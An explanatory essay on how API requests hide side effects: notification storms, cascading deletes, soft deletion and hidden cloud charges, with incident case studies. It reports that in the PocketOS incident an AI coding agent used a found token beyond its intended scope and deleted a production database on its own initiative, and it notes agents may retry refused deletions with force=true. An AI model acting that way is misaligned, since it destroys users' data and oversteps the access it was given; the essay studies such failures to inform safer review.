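In Microsoft Graph, the only evident way to create an event without sending invitations is to leave out the attendees. An event can have 500 attendees, so one request can send 500 invitations. Nicolas760 (2021), in *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, asked Microsoft for a way to copy events between two systems without notifying attendees. A commenter replied the following year that companies moving their calendars to Microsoft 365 feared an "invite storm", and that an older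 Microsoft interface could import meetings without causing one. Microsoft's page for creating events still lists no parameter that prevents invitations from being sent.

The Jira default in the table comes from documentation for version 7.2, which a forum member quoted. According to the same documentation, only an administrator of Jira or of the project can switch the emails off, so an ordinary user's token may be enough to edit an issue but not to stop the emails. Atlassian also lets service agents (staff who answer support requests) edit many issues at once, but by default they can't disable the notifications.

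### A switch that isn't connected

An argument in a request can also be misleading. Monikha (2025), in *Forge issue creation triggers emails even with notifyUsers=false*, describes creating Jira issues with this request:

```
POST /rest/api/3/issue?notifyUsers=false
```

Jira sent the emails anyway. Atlassian's reference page lists no `notifyUsers` argument for creating an issue, so the server probably ignored it, as many servers do with unrecognised arguments. A reviewer who saw this request would reasonably conclude that nobody would get an email.

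Shaun S says in *Add the ability to transition issues via REST without notifying users* that Jira also ignores `notifyUsers` when a request transitions an issue (moves it from one status to another, such as from open to closed). Atlassian's *Deleting Attachments through Rest API and using the parameter notifyUsers=false* records an unresolved bug in two older versions of self-hosted Jira, where deleting an attachment sends emails even when `notifyUsers` is false.

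Dumont's *Implement "notifyUsers" parameter to a number of API calls* asked Atlassian to support the parameter for creating, assigning and transitioning issues. Atlassian declined in August 2024, saying it had to prioritise features that help most of its users.

Where the argument does work, it stops only emails. When Atlassian introduced it for editing issues, a product manager explained that Jira would still record the change in the issue's history, send events to "listeners" (programs that react to events in Jira) and fire webhooks. An edit made with the argument can therefore still set off all the programs that react to edits, and one of them may send its own email.

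### Forty closed issues

Suppose an AI agent tidies up a Jira project by closing 40 old issues. Each has 25 watchers, people who receive updates about it. The agent can close them all with one request, shortened here:

```
POST /rest/api/3/bulk/issues/transition
{"bulkTransitionInputs": [
  {"selectedIssueIdsOrKeys": ["UL-1", "UL-2", ...],
   "transitionId": "31"}]}
```

In this invented project, transition `31` closes an issue, but a reviewer can't tell that from the request. In *Issue with the Bulk transition issue statuses API endpoint*, JacobPuschmannGuth posted a real request of this form, with transitions numbered 2 and 3. It also included the line `"sendBulkNotification": true`, which the agent has left out.

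A request that leaves out the notification parameter still triggers emails if the default is true. cljdoc, a site that hosts documentation for programming libraries, lists the default as true for Jira's bulk move request, and the bulk transition request probably works the same way. When the parameter is true, Jira sends users "a bulk notification email" about the changes, according to AprovanLabs's copy of Atlassian's API description for bulk edits.

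If Jira sent each watcher a separate email for each issue, 40 issues with 25 watchers each would produce 1,000 emails. The number of recipients could range from 25, if the same people watch every issue and get 40 emails each, to 1,000, if nobody watches more than one issue.

A bulk email suggests that Jira combines the changes into one message per person. In that case the number of emails equals the number of people, anywhere from 25 to 1,000. With *W*ᵢ for the set of people watching issue *i*, the two totals are:

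*separate emails = |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |W₄₀|*

*one email per person = |W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ W₄₀|*

Both are at most 1,000 here, but a reviewer would need the lists of watchers to know whether the second is closer to 25.

These totals include only notifications to watchers from the first step of the chain. The notification scheme may also list the person who reported each issue. If the project has a rule that comments "Closed for inactivity" on every closed issue, and comments notify watchers, the rule could cause up to 1,000 more emails. Three webhooks that listen for closed issues would add 120 calls to other programs. Atlassian's *RFC-145* gives a limit of 1,000 issues per bulk transition. With 25 watchers per issue, one approval could cause 25,000 separate notifications to watchers.

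Sending many messages can also affect the sender's account. Google's *Avoid Calendar use limits* says a user who sends 10,000 invitations to people outside their organisation in a short period may be unable to send more for a few hours, or possibly a month. An agent would reach that limit by inviting 100 outside guests to each of 100 events. The parameters of those requests would not show the limit or how close the account was to it.

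### Why messages are hard to take back

Reopening 40 issues or deleting a calendar event doesn't undo what people did after reading about them. Trofimov and Novikov call one version of this problem "phantom compensation". Compensation is a later action meant to cancel an earlier effect. In their example, it works but the damage remains.

Suppose a company's program sends a supplier an offer, and the supplier acts on it, perhaps by ordering materials. If the program then withdraws the offer, the company's records show nothing outstanding, but the supplier's order for materials still stands. The program didn't place that order, so it has no request that would cancel it.

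Trofimov and Novikov point out that the outside party may itself be an AI agent. Such an agent could place its order seconds after the offer arrived, before anyone at the company had reconsidered the offer.

Two of their other examples concern messages sent too early. In one, a hiring program sends an offer letter while it is still waiting for a manager's approval, which the manager then refuses. In the other, a program works on two branches of a plan at once. One branch makes a temporary reservation for a room, and the other sends invitations that name the room. The program then drops the first branch and releases the room. The guests now have directions to a room the company no longer holds, and Trofimov and Novikov note that this would be harmful even if the program could recall the invitations.

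An outsider may have no agreement with the company's software, so the company can't require the outsider to wait for confirmation or to undo what they did. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only available control is preventive, so the program has to manage whether and when an outsider can see the effect. It could ask for a price quote without placing an order, reserve a room with a hold that expires, or simply save the offer letter as a draft until the manager approves it.

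An agent that negotiates for a user can't learn how the other side will react without sending an offer, so holding back every message would stall the negotiation. The software that runs agents currently offers little help. Trofimov and Novikov reviewed six such systems and found that none controls how outsiders react, and MCP's standard tool annotations have no field for who can see an effect.

Undoing an action can send another round of messages. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a developer describes customers who publish a travel itinerary as a series of calendar events and then decide that it isn't ready. When the software deletes the events, Outlook sends every guest a cancellation for each one. With ten events and 25 guests, publishing the itinerary would send 250 invitations, and deleting it would send 250 cancellations.

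Google Calendar can instead notify too few people. According to Google's *Calendar API . events*, deleting an event has its own notification setting, which is also off by default. A program might create an event with `sendUpdates` set to `all` and later delete it without setting the argument. A guest who doesn't use Google Calendar would then have an emailed invitation but might never get a cancellation, and could turn up for the deleted meeting.

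### What silence costs

Switching off calendar notifications can do more harm than sending too many emails. Google says that guests with non-Google addresses can find out about an event only from the email, since it doesn't appear in their calendars automatically. A reviewer who insists on the value `none` to protect these guests may therefore keep them from learning about the meeting. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* warns that `none` can have "significant adverse effects", including events that some users lose altogether. For moving old calendars, it suggests a separate import operation.

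Notifications also let people catch mistakes. If the agent closes 40 issues and three of them still matter, a watcher who gets an email can reopen those three that afternoon. Without the email, the watcher would have to check the issues' history to find the change. The watcher's review is especially valuable for an AI agent's work, because the reviewer who approved the request may have seen only a list of issue numbers and the number 31.

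The case for suppressing notifications is strongest when a program makes many small changes. Dumont's company had a script that created new projects in several services at once, with a set of standard issues in each. He feared that his colleagues would get so many routine emails that they would start to ignore everything from Jira, including messages about changes a person had made and wanted them to read. He wanted to turn off the individual emails and send one summary of the changes across all the services.

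That seems a better default for agents than either extreme, if the summary goes to everyone who would have received the individual emails. The summary should also go out soon enough for the watchers to object. This approach requires the service to have a working switch for turning off the emails, and Jira's `notifyUsers` does not work for creating and closing issues. Webhooks would also still fire, because they do so whether or not Jira sends an email.

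## Deletions that remove more than the named object

A user can reopen a closed issue but may be unable to recover a deleted one. Deleting an issue may also delete its comments and attachments. Programmers call this a cascade: the request names only one object to remove or change, and the server also removes or changes objects that depend on it.

### One identifier, 49 rows

Suppose the rooms company also sells catering. Its database has a table of customers, a table of orders, and a table of order lines, where each line is one item, such as coffee for ten. Ana's firm is customer 310 and has placed 12 orders of three lines each. A program sends this request:

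```
DELETE /v1/customers/310
```

The developers have told the database to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, and an order's lines along with the order. To find out what the request removes, start with the customer and follow these rules until they add nothing new:

1. The customer is 1 row.
2. The customer's 12 orders bring the total to 13.
3. Each order has three lines, so another 36 rows bring the total to 49.
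4. Nothing depends on an order line, so the process stops.

In general, the deleted set of an object *x* is the smallest set that contains *x* and is closed under the cascade rules. "Closed" means that if an object is in the set, so is everything that the rules delete along with it. Writing *y* → *z* for "deleting *y* also deletes *z*", the steps above are:

*D₀ = {x}*

*Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {z : y → z for some y in Dₖ}*

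The request deletes the set *Dₖ* at which the sequence stops growing. Unlike a loop of automation rules, this process always ends, because a finite database eventually has no more rows to add. The word "smallest" is necessary because the whole database also contains customer 310 and is closed under the rules, but the request does not delete the other customers.

What gets deleted depends on the rules and the stored data, neither of which is in the request. The same kind of request removes only one row for a new customer with no orders. If Ana's firm places another three-line order while the request is waiting for approval, the total rises to 53 rows.

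### What the database does with the orders

Most business databases use a language called SQL, in which a developer sets the cascade rule when creating the table of orders:

```
CREATE TABLE orders (
  id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers (id)
    ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

The `REFERENCES` line makes `customer_id` a foreign key, a column whose values must match rows in another table. The `ON DELETE` clause tells the database what to do when someone deletes the matching row. If the developer changes only this clause, the same request has very different results:

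| Rule on `orders` | Result of deleting customer 310 |
|---|---|
| `CASCADE` | The database deletes 49 rows |
| `RESTRICT` or `NO ACTION` | The database refuses, because orders still refer to the customer |
| `SET NULL` | The database deletes 1 row and blanks the customer number on 12 orders |
| `SET DEFAULT` | The database deletes 1 row and moves the 12 orders to a default customer |

If a developer omits a foreign key's `ON DELETE` clause, the default is `NO ACTION`, which, despite its name, blocks the deletion of a row that other rows still reference. With `SET NULL`, deleting a customer removes only that customer's row but clears the customer reference in the related orders, so the company can no longer tell from them whom to bill. A reviewer would therefore want a list of changed rows as well as deleted ones.

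The rules also interact. If orders cascade but order lines use `RESTRICT`, a single order line makes the database refuse the whole request. Some web frameworks apply cascade rules in the server's code, so a reviewer who reads every table definition could still miss a rule.

### Owners, disks and subscriptions

In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, deleting an object can also delete the objects it owns. To run three copies of a website, a developer creates an object called a Deployment. The Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, which creates three Pods, and each Pod runs one copy. The ReplicaSet and the Pods each have an `ownerReferences` field that names their owner. After someone deletes the Deployment, a background process finds the objects left without an owner and deletes them too. An object with two owners normally survives until both are gone.

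The caller can change this behavior with an argument:

```
DELETE /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/web
       ?propagationPolicy=Orphan
```

When a caller deletes a Kubernetes Deployment that runs a website, the `propagationPolicy` argument determines whether the website goes down too. `Orphan` deletes the Deployment but leaves the website running. `Background` deletes the Deployment at once and its dependents afterwards, while `Foreground` deletes the dependents first. If the caller omits the argument, the default depends on the kind of object and on any markers (finalizers) it already has, so a reviewer who sees only a bare DELETE may not know whether it will take the website down.

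A program in Kubernetes requests storage through a claim, which Kubernetes connects to a volume representing the actual disk. Deleting the claim also destroys the disk if the volume's reclaim policy is `Delete`, but keeps it if the policy is `Retain`. For disks that Kubernetes creates on demand, the policy is `Delete` unless an administrator has chosen otherwise.

These rules can combine badly when someone deletes a namespace, which is a named group of objects:

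```
DELETE /api/v1/namespaces/shop
```

When a request deletes a namespace, Kubernetes deletes everything in it, including the persistent volume claims, and then applies each volume's reclaim policy, which determines whether the data survives. The volumes are not in the namespace, so a reviewer who lists its contents won't see those policies.

Raff Technologies (2026), a hosting company, warns that deleting a virtual machine can also delete its disks. Its confirmation dialog asks the user whether to keep or delete each disk.

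Other cascades are product decisions. Deleting a customer through Stripe's API also immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions. Stripe documents this, but a developer who thinks of a customer as a contact record could delete what looks like a duplicate and end a paid subscription. The response confirms the deletion but doesn't list the canceled subscriptions.

### Refusing until the caller insists

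A server can instead refuse to delete an object that has dependents. Google's API design guideline AIP-135 recommends this for objects that may contain others. The delete request should have a field called `force`. If the caller leaves it out and the object has children, the server must return an error. Under this rule, the rooms company would reject the first of these requests and carry out the second:

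```
DELETE /v1/customers/310
DELETE /v1/customers/310?force=true
```

The `force` parameter makes the cascade visible in the request. If the service follows the guideline, a request without `force` can't remove any child objects. A reviewer who sees `force=true` knows to expect a cascade, but needs a preview or a separate query to find out whether it will delete two rows or 49.

Daytona, which provides isolated environments called sandboxes for running code, has a similar check. If a caller tries to delete a volume that sandboxes are using, the server returns a 409 error with the reason. The caller has to list those sandboxes and stop or delete them first, so a reviewer sees several small decisions instead of one large one.

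However, an AI agent that receives the error can easily set `force=true` and try again, just as people learn to click through warnings. The refusal is useful only if someone reconsiders the deletion before the second request is sent.

### PocketOS and the missing word "production"

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company.

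Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces a post of 25 April in which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", which points to Friday 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give that date. An ABC News report, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), implies Saturday 25 April.

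On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the request, which amounts to this:

```
POST https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2
Authorization: Bearer [token]

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

The request body shows that the call deletes a volume, but not that the volume holds live customer data, that it has backups which may be deleted too, or that the deletion can't be undone from the dashboard.

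Railway has confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API ran the deletion immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

Other details come only from the founder, Crane. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credentials problem and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume. He says the call took nine seconds, and that he had created the token to manage web domains, with no warning of how much else it could do. Railway concedes that its token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, but contradicts his claim that every token has full power, since it also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project.

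Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this afterward, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. But a person reviewing the request could easily have made the same guess, because an identifier like `3d2c42fb-...` looks the same in staging and production. The word "production" next to it would have warned the reviewer.

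The two sides also disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the feature's limitations, which supports his account. Abdelwahab writes that the cascade made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

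Railway recovered the data. 6abc reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation, dated 27 April. Before the recovery, people were arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of the bookings.

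Railway's documentation warned that deleting a volume also deleted its backups, so telling a reviewer "This volume has backups" would have been misleading. Google Cloud's *About backups* explains that NetApp Volumes stores backups independently, so customers can restore a volume after losing or deleting it. A reviewer needs to know whether any copy will survive the particular deletion.

This kind of accident can happen without an AI agent. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had lost production data through the same API call. The customer had two volumes attached at the same place, tried to remove one to fix the conflict, and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Seeing the word "production" might not have helped the customer, since both volumes seem to have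 belonged to the same service, but it probably would have helped to see how much data each volume held or when it was last changed.

Railway's warnings about losing a volume and losing its backups were on separate pages. The deletion entry in *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the call permanently deletes the volume and its data, but it doesn't mention backups. A careful reviewer could have read that entry, accepted the loss of the volume, and planned to restore from a backup that the same call would delete.

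### Atlassian and the wrong kind of identifier

On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, the company behind Jira, meant to remove an old app, Insight, from 883 sites belonging to its customers and to itself. Instead, it deleted the sites in 23 minutes. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products.

According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), one team asked another to delete the app but supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the identifiers of the app on those sites. The API accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the app or the site depending on which kind it received, without warning which it would delete.

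An invented version of the two requests shows the problem:

```
{"delete": ["a91f-22c0"]}
{"delete": ["c47e-81b3"]}
```

One deletion could remove an unused app, and the other could remove everything a company has in Jira. Each object's type should have been displayed, ideally with its name. Anyone expecting the name of an app would have stopped at a line such as "Site: Ana's firm, Jira and Confluence, 340 users".

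Atlassian says that peer review before the script ran focused on which endpoint it called and how, and that nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. The endpoint was correct. This shows that reviewers can examine the visible parts of a request, find nothing wrong, and still approve a request that causes serious damage.

Testing didn't catch the mistake either. The team ran the script in staging, but the identifiers didn't exist there. It then ran the script on 30 production sites, which worked because someone had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding, and they belonged to the app. The team then ran it on the other 883 sites. Trying a small batch first is sensible, but its success is little evidence that a larger batch will work if the inputs come from a different source.

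Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the sites had gone through a standard deletion process. Atlassian first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the script started. Most of the affected customers couldn't file a ticket, because the form required the address of a valid site and the script had deleted those addresses. It had also deleted the contact details of site administrators, which Atlassian needed to reach the customers.

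The outage affected 775 customers, some for up to 14 days. Atlassian had backups and, by its own account, lost no more than five minutes of most customers' data. For 57 customers, it first restored some databases to an earlier point and had to recover the rest later.

Restoring the sites was slow partly because other systems, including apps from outside companies, had the sites' identifiers embedded in their records. Atlassian's first method created a new site with new identifiers for each deleted one, so engineers had to update those records. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours for a batch of sites. A second method recreated the deleted records under their old identifiers, which cut the work to about 30 steps and 12 hours per site.

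### UniSuper and the blank field

A request that eventually deletes something may not look like a deletion. UniSuper is an Australian retirement fund with 615,000 members, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). In May 2024, the fund lost a "private cloud", a large group of virtual machines that Google ran for it. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) traced the loss to a mistake in how Google had set up the service.

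Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes how Google's staff created a customer's private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023 and left one parameter blank. The staff didn't know that the system would then default to a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

The tool was internal, but a public API could behave in the same way. Suppose a request to create a private cloud looked like this:

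```
POST /v1/privateClouds
{"name": "unisuper-1", "size": "large", "term": ""}
```

A reviewer would see a creation request with an empty field that looked optional, but not the default value or the deletion it led to. The server could have shown both by filling in the field and displaying the result before creating anything, for example "Ends after one year, then deletes all data automatically". A rule that requires human review for every DELETE request but lets creation requests through would have missed this deletion.

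Google Cloud did not warn UniSuper before the deletion. It says it notifies customers before deletions they request, but this one happened because its own staff had left a parameter blank. Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work.

Early reports suggested that only a backup with another company had saved UniSuper, and The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that the fund would otherwise have lost all the data it stored with Google. But Google later said that the deletion affected one of UniSuper's several private clouds, and that backups in Google's separate storage service survived in the same region. Google credited both those backups and third-party backup software for the recovery.

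### How soft deletion works

After their incidents, Railway and Atlassian both switched to soft deletion. The service first hides the object for a set period, during which someone can restore it. A cleanup program then destroys the data.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. An agent could send the same `volumeDelete` request before and after the change, and only the later deletion would be reversible. In August, Railway's API page still described the deletion as permanent.

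Soft deletion in a database often means writing the deletion time into a column called something like `deleted_at` and excluding that row from all later searches. Because this updates the row instead of deleting it, it doesn't trigger `ON DELETE CASCADE`. If customer 310 has 12 orders, soft-deleting the customer leaves those orders visible, attached to a customer who seems not to exist. Developers have to write the cascade in their own code.

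A soft delete that also hides related rows has to be reversible. Suppose a customer has 12 orders, one of which was cancelled and hidden in March, and someone soft-deletes the customer in May. Restoring the customer should bring back the other 11 orders and leave the cancelled one hidden. The server can do this only if it recorded which rows it hid together.

A delay helps only if someone notices in time. Soft deletion makes this likely because the object stops working at once. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and Atlassian confirmed that its script was the cause 75 minutes after the first deletion. Either company could have reversed the damage if it had had a recovery window of a few hours. UniSuper's private cloud had a year between the mistake and the deletion, but nobody had a reason to check it because it kept working normally.

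Forty-eight hours is a short restoration window for things people use less often. If an agent deletes a reporting database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone opens Monday's report. Railway's employee told antjanlaban that deletions in the dashboard also trigger an email with a restoration link, which makes a short window safer if the right person reads the email.

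The protection may also cover fewer operations than its name suggests. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (May 2026) asked Railway's forum for help after accidentally replacing a database volume. According to the reply, a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours, but wiped contents apparently can't. A reviewer who had learned that "volume deletions are reversible" could approve a wipe on the assumption that it was reversible too.

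Deleted objects can also be hard to restore. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes reattaching a volume of development data that they had deleted by mistake. The command succeeded and the volume's status was "Ready", but it still had a deletion date and the customer couldn't access the data.

### What it costs to keep deleted data

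The cost of storage grows with the length of the window. A company that deletes *r* gigabytes a day and keeps them for *w* days always has *r* × *w* gigabytes of deleted data in storage. If it deletes 200 gigabytes a day and storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte per month, a two-day window holds 400 gigabytes and costs $60 a month, while a 30-day window holds 6,000 gigabytes and costs $900. The longer window is worth paying for to protect a customer database, but probably not to protect temporary files that a program can recreate in a minute.

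Deleted objects can also cause problems if they are not removed immediately. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes an anonymous customer who deleted a service on Railway's free plan and then tried to reinstall it. Railway refused to create the new volume because the old one still counted towards the account's limit. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, another customer, alfer-svg, called `volumeDelete` twice and got a success response each time, but the volume stayed in the list, probably because of the delay window. An AI agent in the same position might conclude that the deletion had failed and try a more forceful method.

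Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company must do so without undue delay unless an exception applies. It normally has a month to act on a request and can extend this by two months for complex cases. If it takes three weeks to process a request and then keeps the data for another 30 days, the data will still exist 51 days after the person asked. Keeping the data for only 48 hours after processing the request is much easier to defend. Soft deletion with no final cleanup does not meet a duty to erase.

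Other laws require companies to keep certain records, such as invoices, for years. In the catering example, a cascade that removes 12 orders might satisfy a customer's request for erasure but break bookkeeping rules. `SET NULL` might suit that case better, provided the invoices still contain what the tax authority needs.

A service that handles personal data usually needs a way to delete it permanently, and someone can use it by mistake. TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian's explanation that its script could either mark data for deletion or, for legal compliance, delete it permanently. In 2022, a team mistakenly ran the script in permanent-deletion mode and with the wrong identifiers.

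Atlassian then promised to block permanent deletion of any customer data that hadn't first been soft-deleted. That November, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions, and announced a delay for deleting whole sites. Requiring soft deletion first is safer than offering both modes in one script. If permanent deletion is a separate operation that works only on objects already marked as deleted, and needs a credential that everyday scripts and agents don't have, one mistaken request can hide a customer's data without destroying it.

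## Charges that do not appear in the request

A company that keeps deleted files for another 30 days also pays to store them for that time, but the DELETE request doesn't show this charge. A reviewer can rarely work out the cost of a request to a paid service from the request alone, because the price is on a web page and the quantity is often in the service's database.

The cost of a request has four parts:

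*cost = fixed fee per call + unit price × quantity + later recurring cost + charges set off elsewhere*

A request's arguments almost never include a price. They sometimes include the quantity, such as "10 seats", but often they only name a table or a team, from which the server works out the quantity. The recurring cost depends on how long someone keeps what the request creates. Programs that react to the request can also cause charges elsewhere. For example, if each booking makes another company send Ana a text message, somebody pays for the text.

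### A fee for looking at the bill

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a service called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they have spent. Programs can get the same figures through an API, for which AWS charged $0.01 per request in June 2026. These requests only read data, so a rule that approves all read-only requests would allow them despite the charge.

The fee can also be higher than one cent. A customer can combine several billing views into one, and AWS then charges one cent for each source view, or $0.05 for a view with five sources. If the response is too long for one page, AWS counts each page as a separate request. Three pages from a view with five sources would cost $0.15, and the caller may not know how many pages there are until the response arrives.

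These charges are small unless a program repeats the request. A dashboard that sends a request every minute makes 1,440 requests a day. At $0.01 per request, that costs $14.40 a day, or $432 over 30 days. At $0.15 per request, the 30-day cost would be $6,480. Nearly all of that would be wasted, because AWS updates its billing information at most three times a day. Someone reviewing one of these requests needs to know how often the program will send it.

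### Ten rows for $250

BigQuery is Google Cloud's service for searching very large tables. Suppose the rooms company has a table of every click on its website, and the table holds 40 tebibytes (TiB), each about 1.1 trillion bytes. An AI agent wants to see what the data looks like and proposes this:

```
POST /bigquery/v2/projects/rooms-data/queries
{"query": "SELECT * FROM web.clicks LIMIT 10",
 "useLegacySql": false}
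```

This looks like about the smallest query anyone could send. But under its default pricing BigQuery charges for the data it reads, and `LIMIT 10` usually reduces only the number of rows it returns. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* gave a price of $6.25 per TiB in June 2026, after one free TiB a month. If the company has already used its free TiB, the query costs:

*40 TiB × $6.25 per TiB = $250*

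The asterisk increases the charge because it selects every column, and BigQuery charges only for the columns a query selects. If the table had 20 equally sized columns and the agent selected only two, BigQuery would read 4 TiB and charge $25.

The price can also depend on things that are not in the request. The query is free if BigQuery can answer it from a stored copy of an earlier result. If the company has switched to capacity pricing, it pays for computing time instead of data. If the table is "clustered", meaning that BigQuery stores it in blocks organised by the values in certain columns, `LIMIT` can lower the price. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* explains that BigQuery then stops reading once it has enough rows.

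Cancelling the query may not save any money, since Google Cloud can still charge up to the full cost. It is better to call BigQuery's `tabledata.list` instead, which returns rows from a table for free. A dry run would also have shown beforehand how much data the query would process. A reviewer who knew this could reject the query and still let the agent see its ten rows.

### Charges that continue after the request

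Suppose the agent saves the full result of such a query as a new table, so it can experiment without changing the original. The query costs $250 once. Google Cloud's example price for storage is $23.552 per TiB per month, so the new 40 TiB table costs about $942 a month to store. After eight days the company has paid more to store the copy than to make it, and the charge continues until someone deletes the table.

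The price falls if nobody changes the table for 90 days. Google Cloud's price page describes the drop as approximately 50%, but the rates it lists for this type of storage fall by only about 30%, which would make the monthly charge about $655.

BigQuery can limit this cost by automatically deleting new tables after a set time. If an administrator makes this the default, a request to create a table need not mention it. This is useful for an agent's temporary copies, but the same kind of unseen default led to the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. A reviewer who sees no expiry time in a request can't tell whether the table will cost money for years or be deleted next week.

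Some recurring charges are too small to be worth a reviewer's time. Switching on hourly figures in Cost Explorer starts a daily charge that depends on how many resources the customer runs. In AWS's example, one virtual machine that runs all month adds $0.003 to the monthly bill, so a thousand would add about $3.

### Free deletions with a fee

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists deletion as a free operation, but deleting a file can still trigger a charge for storage.

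Archive storage is a cheap class of storage for files that people rarely read. In return for the low price, Google Cloud requires a minimum of 365 days. If a customer deletes a file sooner, Google Cloud charges for the remaining days at once. Suppose the rooms company put 100 TiB (102,400 gibibytes) of meeting recordings into archive storage 30 days ago, and a program now deletes them to save money. At the June 2026 rate of $0.000001644 per gibibyte per hour, the charge for the other 335 days is:

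*102,400 × 335 × 24 × $0.000001644 ≈ $1,353*

Deleting the recordings saves the company nothing for eleven months, because keeping them for the rest of the year would have cost the same. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives a smaller example, with 1,000 GB stored in a class that has a 90-day minimum. Storing the data for 60 days costs $14, and deleting it on day 60 adds a $7 fee.

AWS has similar minimums of 90 or 180 days for its archive classes. Overwriting a file counts as deleting the old version, so a PUT can also trigger the early-deletion fee. In Google Cloud, a program that rewrites a file to move it to another storage class can trigger the fee too, but Google Cloud's own lifecycle rules can make the same move without it.

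Changing a setting can cost more than deleting everything. Google Cloud has a feature called Autoclass that moves files between storage classes according to how often people use them. A program can switch it on with a short request:

```
PATCH /storage/v1/b/room-recordings
{"autoclass": {"enabled": true}}
```

Turning on Autoclass triggers several one-time charges for existing files. For the 30-day-old recordings, the company would pay the same $1,353 for moving them out of archive storage early, a retrieval fee of $0.05 per gibibyte, or $5,120, and a small operation charge for most files. The total is more than $6,470, and turning Autoclass off again immediately doesn't cancel these charges.

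The name "Autoclass" doesn't indicate that enabling the setting can incur a charge. Autoclass might well save money over several years, or cost almost nothing to enable in a new bucket (a named container for files). To predict the effect on cost, the reviewer would need to know what files are in the bucket and when they were added.

### Paying for everyone on the team

Many services charge for each user, so adding people to a group can be a purchase. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot to companies by the seat. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot user management* includes this request, which I shorten here only by leaving out the headers:

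```
POST /enterprises/ENTERPRISE/copilot/billing/selected_enterprise_teams
{"selected_enterprise_teams":
  ["engteam1", "engteam2", "engteam3"]}
```

The request buys a seat for every member of the three teams, and GitHub bills the enterprise. A reviewer sees the teams' names but not how many members they have. The number of new seats appears only in the response, which in GitHub's example is `{"seats_created": 5}`. At an invented price of $20 per seat per month, five seats would cost $100 a month and 500 would cost $10,000, but the request could look the same.

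Even a list of the team's members wouldn't be enough to work out the price, because GitHub counts a person once however many teams they belong to. Adding a team of 40 could create anywhere from 0 to 40 new seats. If the company later removes the team, its members keep Copilot until the end of the billing cycle, and the company presumably pays for them until then.

An invitation to a private repository can also add a charge, but its path has no word like `billing` to show the reviewer that money is involved. According to GitHub's *People who consume a license in an organization*, organizations on its Team plan pay for outside collaborators on their private repositories. Inviting a contractor to one private repository can therefore add a paid license, but inviting the same contractor to a second does not add another.

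### Plan changes that charge a customer

A request can also take money from someone outside the company that sends it. Suppose the rooms company uses Stripe to charge Ana's firm $100 on the first of each month. On 15 May, a program moves the firm to a $200 plan:

```
POST /v1/subscriptions/sub_1a2b
items[0][id]=si_3c4d
items[0][price]=price_5e6f
```

By default Stripe prorates the change, which means that it adjusts the bill for the part of the month spent on each plan. The firm has paid $100 for May but will use the more expensive plan for half of it, so it owes another $50. Stripe's *Update a subscription* describes a setting, `proration_behavior`, that decides when the firm pays this, if at all:

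| `proration_behavior` | Charge on 15 May | Charge on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| `create_prorations`, or left out | $0 | $250 |
| `always_invoice` | $50 | $200 |
| `none` | $0 | $200 |

Stripe's *Prorations* adds that the calculation is exact to the second, so the price changes while the request waits for approval. With `always_invoice`, the upgrade would cost about $97 at the start of 2 May and about $6 at the start of 30 May. A program can preview the invoice and then use the same calculation date in the request, so that the customer pays the amount in the preview.

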